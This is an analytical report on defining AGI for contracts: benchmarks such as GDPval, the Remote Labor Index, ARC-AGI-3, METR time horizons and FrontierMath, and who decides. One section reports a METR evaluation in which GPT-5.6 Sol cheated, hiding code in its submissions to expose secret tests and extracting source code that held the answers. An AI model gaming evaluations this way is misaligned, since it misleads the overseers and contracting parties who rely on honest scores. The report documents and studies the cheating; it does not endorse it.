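A drafter can avoid the problem by fixing a basket of work and valuing it at the prices of a named year, as statisticians do for inflation. Mazeika and colleagues built such a measure, called autoflation. They take the price that people charged for each project in a fixed set, replace it with the AI's cost wherever an AI delivers acceptable work for less, and report the percentage by which the total falls. In the example above, the cost of the basket drops from $100 billion to $73 billion, so autoflation is 27 per cent. When AI makes work cheaper, this measure counts the saving as progress towards the threshold. The drawback is that the basket slowly stops resembling the economy.

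Weighting by pay is not obviously right either. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that it is a mistake to base a test on shares of GDP or a list of occupations, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, and the best model scored 12 per cent on the rest. That choice suits their aim of tracking the progress of the strongest models. But interpreting "most economically valuable work" this way would replace the work people do now with the work AI companies hope to sell.

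### Two attempts to measure the phrase

Two tests come close to the charter's wording, though neither is used to decide whether a system is AGI. The first is OpenAI's *GDPval*. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those whose tasks are mostly digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files it needed and a finished product. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

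For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with another professional's, without being told which was which. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

The second test is the Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 freelance projects, most of them commissioned by real clients. One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a minute-long animated advertisement to go with a recorded voice. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether the AI's is at least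 as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 per cent in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports the leaderboard of 10 November, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the test conditions also changed. Scale Labs' copy of the leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives the original budget as $30 a project. By July the testers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours, and they had added a second AI agent to criticise each draft.

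Each test has in effect settled the terms that the charter left open.

| Open term | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Which humans | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | The professional who did the original project |
| Which work | 44 mostly digital occupations | 23 categories of freelance work on a computer |
| "Most" by what weight | Same number of tasks for every occupation | Number of projects; dollars reported separately |
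| "Outperform" | A tie counts as success | A tie counts, if a client would accept the work |
| Cost | Outside the main score | Outside the main score; see autoflation |
| Autonomy | Full instructions, one attempt | Whole project, no contact with the client |
| Which year | US output and wages of 2024 | Mostly projects from the five years before 2025 |

Different tests can give very different results for the same model. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent on GDPval, which is clearly "most", but no more than 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. A supplier could have cited the GDPval score to end a licence, while its customer cited the Remote Labor Index score to keep it.

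The kind of work explains more of the difference in results than its length does. GDPval leans towards documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas the index includes architecture, video and 3D design, where a system has to operate specialist software and check what it sees. Freelance projects take longer than GDPval tasks, which gives them more chances to go wrong, but the Center for AI Safety found that success does not fall as human working time rises. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but take minutes to do coding that takes a person hours. Graders are also asked different questions, and a report can be better than a rival report and still have a fault that would make a client refuse to pay.

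GDPval also gives the model all the context it needs for each task. In offices, finding out what a task requires is often much of the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance dropped when they supplied less context. The index sets a stricter standard for finishing the job, but it also excludes work that needs conversation with a client or cooperation in a team. Neither covers manual work, so a perfect score on both would not settle whether a system meets the charter's phrase if that phrase includes jobs such as nursing or building.

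The choice of grader can change the result by more than a year of progress used to. When the Center for AI Safety replaced human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for the humans. Experts also disagree with one another. On GDPval, two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, so the outcome of a clause with a 50 per cent threshold would depend on who was grading.

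A contract that named GDPval in 2025 would also have needed a rule for new versions. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, have no GDPval row. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, runs an adapted version, but it reports Elo points, which rank models against each other and do not measure whether they beat people. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor on that scale, apparently in part because it took far fewer steps per task, though it improved on several other tests of office work. OpenAI has moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.2 percentage points over its predecessor on that test but gives no overall score, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model has passed a given threshold.

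### Levels instead of a single line

A drafter can also define AGI on a scale with several steps, rather than assume that it arrives on one day. A 2023 OpenAI blog post, quoted in VentureBeat, calls the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If that is right, a scale describes AGI better than a yes-or-no definition.

*Levels of AGI*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, is the best-known scale of this kind. It grades systems separately by performance and generality, so a chess program can reach the highest performance level as a narrow system but have no rank as a general one. OpenAI's own scale, which the press reported in July 2024, also has five levels, but each describes a different kind of ability. The rows below match levels by number only, so levels in the same row are not equivalent.

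| Level | Google DeepMind: how well it performs | OpenAI: what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Chatbots: hold a conversation |
| 2 | Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult | Reasoners: solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Expert: better than 90 per cent of skilled adults | Agents: act on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Virtuoso: better than 99 per cent | Innovators: help with inventions |
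| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Organisations: do the work of a whole organisation |

DeepMind's scale, as Aguilera Briones summarises it, rated the leading language models of the time as "Emerging AGI". In DeepMind's paper, what most people had meant by AGI corresponded to "Competent AGI", a level no public system had reached. Today's models might well rank higher, but someone would have to assess them against the scale.

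DeepMind's percentiles specify which humans an AI is compared with. They also allow a contract to attach a different consequence to each level. In the hospital licence, a false trigger at the end of the fourth year cost the customer $180 million, because every right ended at once. If each of four levels ended a quarter of the rights by value, one mistaken finding would cost $45 million, which the parties might find easier to settle. However, they would have four thresholds to dispute instead of one.

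Percentiles don't determine which tasks belong on the list, or how many of them a system must do at a given level to count as general. Someone still has to decide how to give a single rank to a system that is expert in law, competent in medicine and very poor at video editing. A further weakness of OpenAI's scale is that its order is only a guess about the future. A system might help with inventions (level 4) before anyone can trust it with a week of tasks (level 3).

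The scale also became awkward for OpenAI in its talks with Microsoft. In June 2025 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not released an internal paper on the five levels, and that the paper could have made it harder for the company to declare AGI. OpenAI described the paper as an early attempt at terminology, not scientific research. If OpenAI had published a scale and put its own models near the bottom, Microsoft could have quoted the paper in court to challenge a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board. The charter's vaguer phrase would not have given Microsoft that argument.

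### For and against vague wording

The main advantage of a vague definition is that parties can agree to it. In 2019 OpenAI and Microsoft did not have to agree on physical work, wages or the job mix of any particular year, and a negotiation over all that might have ended without a deal. A broad phrase also leaves room to adapt, whereas a task list soon becomes outdated. OpenAI presents this flexibility as a strength in *Our principles* (2026), where it says it intends to update its positions as it learns more and promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds that the new text focuses less on AGI than the charter did. Changing a contract, unlike a company's own mission, requires the consent of the other party, which may by then have reasons to refuse.

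Waiting makes sense if time will bring the missing knowledge, but Aguilera Briones doubts that it will. The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. A word for such a concept, like "art" or "democracy", both describes a thing and praises it, so competent speakers keep disagreeing however much evidence they share. The 2023 dispute over "sparks" of AGI fits this idea well. A research team claimed to see these sparks in an early frontier model. Critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

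The objection is only half right about the charter's phrase. Some of its open terms concern facts that emerge later, such as what a system costs to run or how much supervision it needs. A drafter in 2019 could not have known these, so it was reasonable to leave room for them. But whether to count tasks or wages, and whether nursing belongs on the list, are choices that no later discovery will settle, and they get harder to make over time. Before anyone knows what the first strong systems will be good at, neither side can easily tell which method of counting will favour it, so both have some reason to pick a fair one. Once a system passes when tasks are counted but fails when wages are, each side knows which method it prefers and how much money depends on the choice.

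How much an unclear definition matters depends on what the word is used for. In September 2026 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and a dialogue between the United States and China brought the phrase "super intelligence" into politics. Officials can discuss the dangers of superintelligence for years without agreeing on where it begins. But if a government's duty to inspect or halt a system ever depended on the word, they would face all the questions that the charter leaves open. They would also have no existing human job to show them what performance far beyond the human level looks like.

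The parties to a licence could keep the charter's idea but settle the choices when they sign. Their definition could require the system to do work at least as good as the median professional's, without human correction and for no more than the professional's fee, on a fixed list of tasks that accounted for more than half of the wages for computer-based work in 2025. Someone would still need to run the comparison, and the definition would not cover physical work such as bricklaying. But the customer and the supplier would know what they had agreed to, and they would discover any disagreement over the list before the customer had rebuilt its products around the models.

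## Benchmark scores and measured task length

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, usually with a public leaderboard. A contract term such as "scores at least 85 per cent on test X" is less precise than it looks, because a model's score also depends on the version of the test, the software around the model, the budget, the number of attempts and the marking rule. If the contract specifies only the test's name and a percentage, the parties will argue about the rest once they know which choice favours them.

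### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. It published both results on the same day in September 2026. If the hospital licence ended at 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the supplier could cite the official score of 99.9 per cent to claim that the licence had ended, and the customer could dispute this by citing the official score of 62.7 per cent.

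A harness is the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

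OpenAI had complained about the plain version in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, lost its private reasoning after every move and its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but scores in ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra also rose.

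ARC Prize now reports both results. It values the Standard harness for comparing companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. For the licence, the Provider Adapter score is arguably the better guide, since the hospital-software company buys the model together with its supplier's memory features. A regulator comparing several developers would find the Standard score more useful. Either choice is defensible if the drafter makes it before anyone has seen the scores, because afterwards people tend to pick the number they like or mix the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, to scores from different harnesses. TNW had itself printed the comparison.

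Even when tests use the same harness, they can differ in budget and in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
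| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

A spending limit of $20,000 would have ruled out every complete run in the Standard harness but allowed four in the other, so it could have unintentionally settled the dispute about software. The number of attempts also matters, because the well-known 99.9 per cent in the table is the best of six results. A clause requiring 99 per cent would have been met at only one of the six effort levels.

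Scores also depend on which games are used. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the leaderboard and 13.3 per cent on the public games. The human-level score is also unclear. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent, because most people waste moves. On that estimate, a threshold of 85 per cent is well above the average person's score.

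### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reports a score as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The revised version gives o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, a horizon of around 110 minutes.

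The measurement has three steps. People with the relevant expertise do each task against the clock. The model then attempts each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, reads off the point where it crosses 50 per cent. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which one can write as

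P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 40-hour horizon therefore fails half the time on tasks that take a person about a working week. If b is 1, the same model has an 80% horizon of 10 hours, so a clause has to specify the success rate as well as the task length.

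The number of attempts can matter even more. METR uses the share of attempts that succeed. If a contract instead counted a task as done when any of eight attempts succeeded, the same model's horizon would be eleven times as long, assuming b is 1 and the attempts are independent. Real attempts are less independent, since a model often repeats its own mistakes, so the horizon would still lengthen, but by less.

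Long horizons are hard to measure because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. When a model completes nearly every task in the test, the estimate of where its success rate drops to one half depends on a few very long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable.

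Shorter horizons have drawn similar criticism. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the range from one to four hours had rested on 14 tasks whose topics were public, so a developer could train for them. It also pointed to a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR employee replied that several other curves fit the data and still show exponential growth across models. That is a fair defence of the long-run trend, but a licence depends on a single model's value. A note on the method's limits from METR (2026) gives little weight to whether a new model is just below the previous best or 20 per cent above it, but that difference would determine whether the model met a contract threshold set between those two values.

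Later corrections can also move a measurement across a threshold. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20 per cent, so a model measured at 45 hours could have dropped to 36. Under a 40-hour clause, the customer would have lost its licence after the first measurement and had grounds to demand it back after the correction.

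### A 40-hour clause and a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its usual harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or breaks a task's rules instead of solving the task. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

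METR calculated the horizon under three marking rules. The table applies each to an invented clause with a threshold of 40 hours.

| How the marker treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Does the estimate reach 40 hours? | Does the lower end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
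| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes | Unknown |

Each of the three rules has a drawback. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks on which the estimate depends. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but a 40-hour clause would need a numerical estimate.

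A supplier that wanted the licence to end would ask the tester to accept results obtained by cheating. The supplier might also influence how often cheating occurs, because METR believes that prompts and a task's exact wording can change the rate. The contract would therefore have to specify the instructions as well as the tasks.

METR's report also shows why a drafter needs to check the tester's agreement with the supplier. OpenAI gave METR access under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If the supplier in the licence had the same right, the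 customer might never see a result that hurt the supplier's case.

Ordinary percentage scores also have margins of error. If the problems on a 43-problem test are treated as a sample from a larger pool, a score of 85 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points either way. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,200 problems, and difficult problems are expensive to write.

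### Faulty tests and exhausted tests

The 43 problems are a real set that makes up Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Tier 4 began in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some of those errors may not have affected the answer. But where an answer key is wrong, a correct response is marked wrong, so a clause that required 95 per cent could have been impossible to meet with correct answers alone.

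Three months later, the corrected test was too easy. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra as 97.6 per cent. OpenAI's launch announcement rounds this to 98, which is enough to decide whether a clause with a 98 per cent threshold is met. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between strong systems.

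SWE-bench Verified failed in a different way. It consists of 500 faults from real software projects, and a model has to repair each one so that a set of hidden tests passes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. Those problems make up 16 per cent of the whole set, so a model that repaired every fault correctly could have scored as little as 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that had memorised the expected repair could pass a faulty test that would reject a different but correct one. A clause set at 90 per cent might therefore have favoured a model that had memorised repairs over a more skilled one.

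These cases give a rough idea of how long a named test remains usable.

| Test | Came into use | What ended its use for a high threshold | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI's audit, February 2026 | 18 |
| METR's first set of tasks | March 2025 | Replacement by version 1.1, January 2026 | 10 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Saturation, September 2026 | 14 |
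| ARC-AGI-3 with the developer's own harness | March 2026 | Astra's 99.9 per cent, September 2026 | 6 |

The tests lasted a year on average, so a ten-year contract might need about ten of them. The sample is small and leans towards tests that developers like to advertise. Tests that attract less effort or involve messier work could last longer. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was still below half after thirteen months, but it had started close to zero, so even that test seems unlikely to last a decade.

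A time horizon has no maximum score, but METR still needs tasks on which it can time a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 145,000 hours in ten years, or more than 70 years of full-time work. METR would run out of such tasks long before then.

In 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question on when the first "weakly general" AI system would be announced. Under criteria written by the site's users, a single system has to pass a conversation test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, score 90 per cent on a test of common-sense pronoun puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*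 after less than 100 hours of play. Some of these criteria have become hard to apply, though they were sensible when written. The Loebner contest has not run since 2019, and developers now have little reason to spend money on an old video game. The SAT condition also allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than ten, so a rule that made sense when researchers trained systems on small, known collections may disqualify it.

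In July 2026 Metaculus still listed a forecast of August 2028 for this question. Part of that wait is probably for someone to run the right tests on the right system, rather than for the capability itself. The site's question on a stronger form of general AI also requires the system to assemble a detailed model car using a robot. A system that could do all the billing, scheduling and correspondence in a hospital would still fail if nobody had connected it to a robot. A contract that used either set of criteria could easily fail to trigger when it should, because its drafters would have described the frontier of AI at the time they wrote it.

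### A composite score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test intended to stay useful for longer. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides this into ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, on which most modern IQ tests draw. The test leaves out physical and sensory abilities such as smell, touch and movement. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 per cent of the score, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

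| Ability, out of 10 | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

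Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks in words, with examples, so that an assessor can use the best test questions available at the time. The definition would therefore remain usable even if models reached near-perfect scores on a particular dataset. To detect models trained on the answers, they recommend rephrasing the questions or using similar ones.

The drawback is that anyone may do the grading, and two people may arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable. In the licence, the supplier's expert could give one score and the customer's expert another. The published scores are also out of date. The project's website still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the original scores in November 2026. The parties to a contract that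 used this measure would have to pay for a fresh assessment of every new model.

Adding up the ten abilities lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

A(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

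The s values are the ten scores, and setting p to 1 gives their ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more, and at −1 a single score near zero brings the total close to zero. Fourati takes the mean result over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's total from 58 per cent, the figure in an earlier version of the scores, to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 per cent. GPT-5 would therefore meet a clause set at 50 per cent under the ordinary average but not under Fourati's method, although both use the same test results.

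At p = 0, Fourati's average becomes a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories should make the whole result zero. Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number and gets 16 per cent, but a number a thousand times smaller would have given about 8 per cent. Fourati points out that 24 per cent is also close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

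Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn, whereas a system that cannot store anything new can't build on experience, so the two failures should not lower the score equally. Reynolds's example weights, based mainly on how closely each ability is associated with general intelligence in humans, include 14 per cent for reasoning, 13 for mathematics, 6 for speed and 7 for storing memories. But they give memory storage less than the original 10 per cent. Applying them to the table raises GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64. Human data may be a poor guide to systems that can't form memories, because nearly everyone who sits an intelligence test can form them.

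A simpler solution would be to set a minimum score for each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total. If the licence required at least 8 out of 10 in every ability, GPT-5 would fail however the abilities were weighted. The drawback of such strict rules, Fourati notes, is that the result changes only when the weakest ability improves.

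Reynolds's other objection is that most tests measure a model only once. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70 per cent on reasoning, then 30 per cent on similar problems in a new session a day later. A practical remedy is to test again after a delay, without the earlier conversation, and check whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses has held. Reynolds suspects that long conversation histories and search tools can disguise a missing memory. But a customer may not care whether its system stores a patient's insurer in its trained parameters or in a file, as long as the file comes with the product. This is the harness question again, and the parties have to settle it in the contract the same way for both tests.

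### Terms for a benchmark clause

A drafter can fix many of these faults. The licence's existing list of 500 office tasks, with a threshold of 90 per cent, could serve as a proxy. The terms below are invented, and other choices would be reasonable.

| Term to fix | Possible wording in the hospital licence |
|---|---|
| System | The version on sale to the customer, with its normal safeguards |
| Task set and version | The 500 tasks agreed at signing; corrections apply only to later tests |
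| Harness | The supplier's commercial product, with no tools or instructions added for the test |
| Spending limit | For each task, no more than a clerk's pay for the same work |
| Attempts | Three runs at the same settings; the average counts |
| Cheating | Counts as failure; if it affects more than 5 per cent of tasks, the tester repairs the test and starts again |
| Tester | A firm that both parties pay and that reports to both in full |
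| Margin of error | The lower end of the 95% interval must exceed 90 per cent |
| Durability | A second test after thirty days, in new sessions, must give the same result |
| Replacement | A new task list every second year, or earlier if the tester finds the old one faulty or leaked |

Specifying which system is being assessed prevents a supplier from counting another system's achievements as evidence. AGI Society, a research society for the field, warns about this risk in connection with OpenAI's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in fluid mechanics. OpenAI attributed the proof to an unreleased model stronger than Astra, so the proof was not evidence of what Astra could do.

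Under the rule on margins, a system tested on 500 tasks would need to complete about 462, or 92.4 per cent, before the lower end of the interval passed 90 per cent. This protects the customer from losing its licence through a lucky run, but the supplier bears the risk that a system good enough to meet the threshold will not trigger the clause. The parties could compensate by choosing a slightly lower threshold.

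A private task set reduces the risk that the supplier trains on the answers. But if the model runs on the supplier's computers, every task passes through them, and a dishonest supplier could keep a copy. The tester can hold back part of the set for a final test and retire each task after use. This is expensive, which is another reason to budget for replacement tasks when the contract is signed.

Replacing a test also requires converting the threshold, since 90 per cent on a harder list is a stricter condition. The tester can run both lists on the same models and find which score on the new list corresponds to 90 per cent on the old one. METR did something like this for version 1.1 of its tasks, but it did not retest models from before 2023 and had to combine their old values with the new ones. The licence should therefore oblige the supplier to keep a few older models available. Even then,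 the match is least certain at the top of the range, where different systems now get similar scores on the old list.

### Success that does not carry over to work

All these repairs make a score a more trustworthy measure of performance on the test, but they do little to show that a high-scoring system can do the job. Even without cheating or mistakes, a system can score well and still be unable to do the job. ARC Prize, which does not regard Astra's result as proof of AGI, describes ARC-AGI-3 as a bounded set of games with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

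Whether GPT-6 Astra counted as general would again depend on the choice of test. It scored 99.9 per cent on the puzzle games with OpenAI's own features and 97.6 per cent on research-level mathematics. AGI Society also reports OpenAI's figures of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. On the Remote Labor Index, the model completed about a fifth of the freelance projects.

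Time horizons vary at least as much between kinds of work. METR's tasks mostly involve software and research. METR reports in its note on limitations that horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If the same ratio held for a model with a 40-hour horizon in software, its horizon for on-screen work would be only 24 minutes to an hour. A hospital's billing clerks spend much of the day clicking through forms, so a 40-hour clause might end the licence while the model still struggled with the work the hospital wanted. The ratio comes from earlier models and may be smaller now, but a drafter cannot assume that it is.

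The parties also cannot rely on price to pick representative tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a test made up of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. According to METR's note, the reason is unknown. If neither the length of a job nor its price reliably predicts success outside the tested field, adding more tasks of the same kind will not make the test representative of other fields.

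The customer could instead insist on a trial in its own billing office, with real patients' accounts, incomplete records and insurers who change their forms without notice. It would probably learn more from a three-month trial than from any public leaderboard. But the trial would be slow, its result would depend partly on how well the customer's staff cooperated, and no outsider could repeat it under the same conditions. Someone would also have to decide whether the system had done well enough.

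## Decisions by a board or an expert panel

If the hospital-software company and its supplier cannot agree on a test, they can still agree on who will decide. A board or panel can weigh a trial in the billing office against leaderboard scores and the clerks' complaints, and it can judge systems that nobody imagined when the parties signed the contract. But the result depends on who the members are, what evidence they see and how they understand the question.

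### Three possible deciders

A contract may let the supplier's board decide alone whether a system counts as advanced AI, as OpenAI's board could under the 2019 contract. It may instead let the board decide but give the customer a limited right to object, for example through a promise not to dispute the finding unreasonably. The two sides may also leave the decision to outsiders.

| | Supplier's board alone | Supplier's board, with a limited right to object | Outside panel |
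|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Everything the supplier has, including unreleased systems | The same for the board; the customer sees what the contract makes the supplier disclose | What the parties hand over, plus any tests the panel may run |
| Standard | The board's honest reading of the definition | A finding, or an objection, that a reasonable firm could make | The contract's instructions, or the members' own views if it has none |
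| Challenge | A lawsuit claiming bad faith or a misreading of the contract | A dispute over what is reasonable | Usually only for fraud, bias or a failure to follow instructions |

OpenAI's board knew the most about the company's systems but was not a neutral judge. VentureBeat reported that in late 2023 it had six members, three of whom ran the company: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, noted as a safeguard that a majority of the members were supposed to hold no shares in OpenAI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual to give a board such a specific question but saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a possible "big dispute" with Microsoft, whose interest in profit could conflict with the non-profit's mission.

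Within days of that article, the board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Only one of the six directors kept a seat. The dismissal was not about the AGI clause, but if staff and a business partner can force out a board in a week, that board is poorly placed to make a decision that would cost them billions.

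The effect of a right to object depends on which side prevails when both positions are reasonable. Aguilera Briones found that the same systems could be AGI under one family of definitions and not under another, so a reasonable firm could nearly always defend either answer. If any reasonable objection can block a finding of AGI, the customer keeps its licence almost indefinitely. But if any reasonable finding stands despite objections, the customer has little more protection than under the 2019 contract. The profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added in 2023 instead required Microsoft to approve the board's method, which let the parties argue about the method before they knew what answer it would give.

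### The panel of October 2025

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI gave an outside panel the power to confirm or reject a declaration of AGI. OpenAI described the panel only as independent and expert. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* asked who would sit on it, who would choose them and how they would decide. The companies dropped the clause six months later without publishing answers. The announcement contained no definition of AGI, so it is hard to accept TechRadar's claim that the deal helped to "cement the definition of AGI" as a formal technical milestone.

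The word "verify" was ambiguous too. It could mean that the panel would decide for itself whether the system was AGI, or only that it would check whether OpenAI had reasonable grounds for saying so. In a borderline case, the panel might reject the claim under the first reading but approve it under the second. Outsiders also could not tell whether the panel could run its own tests, how long it had to decide, or whether OpenAI could resubmit the same system soon after a rejection.

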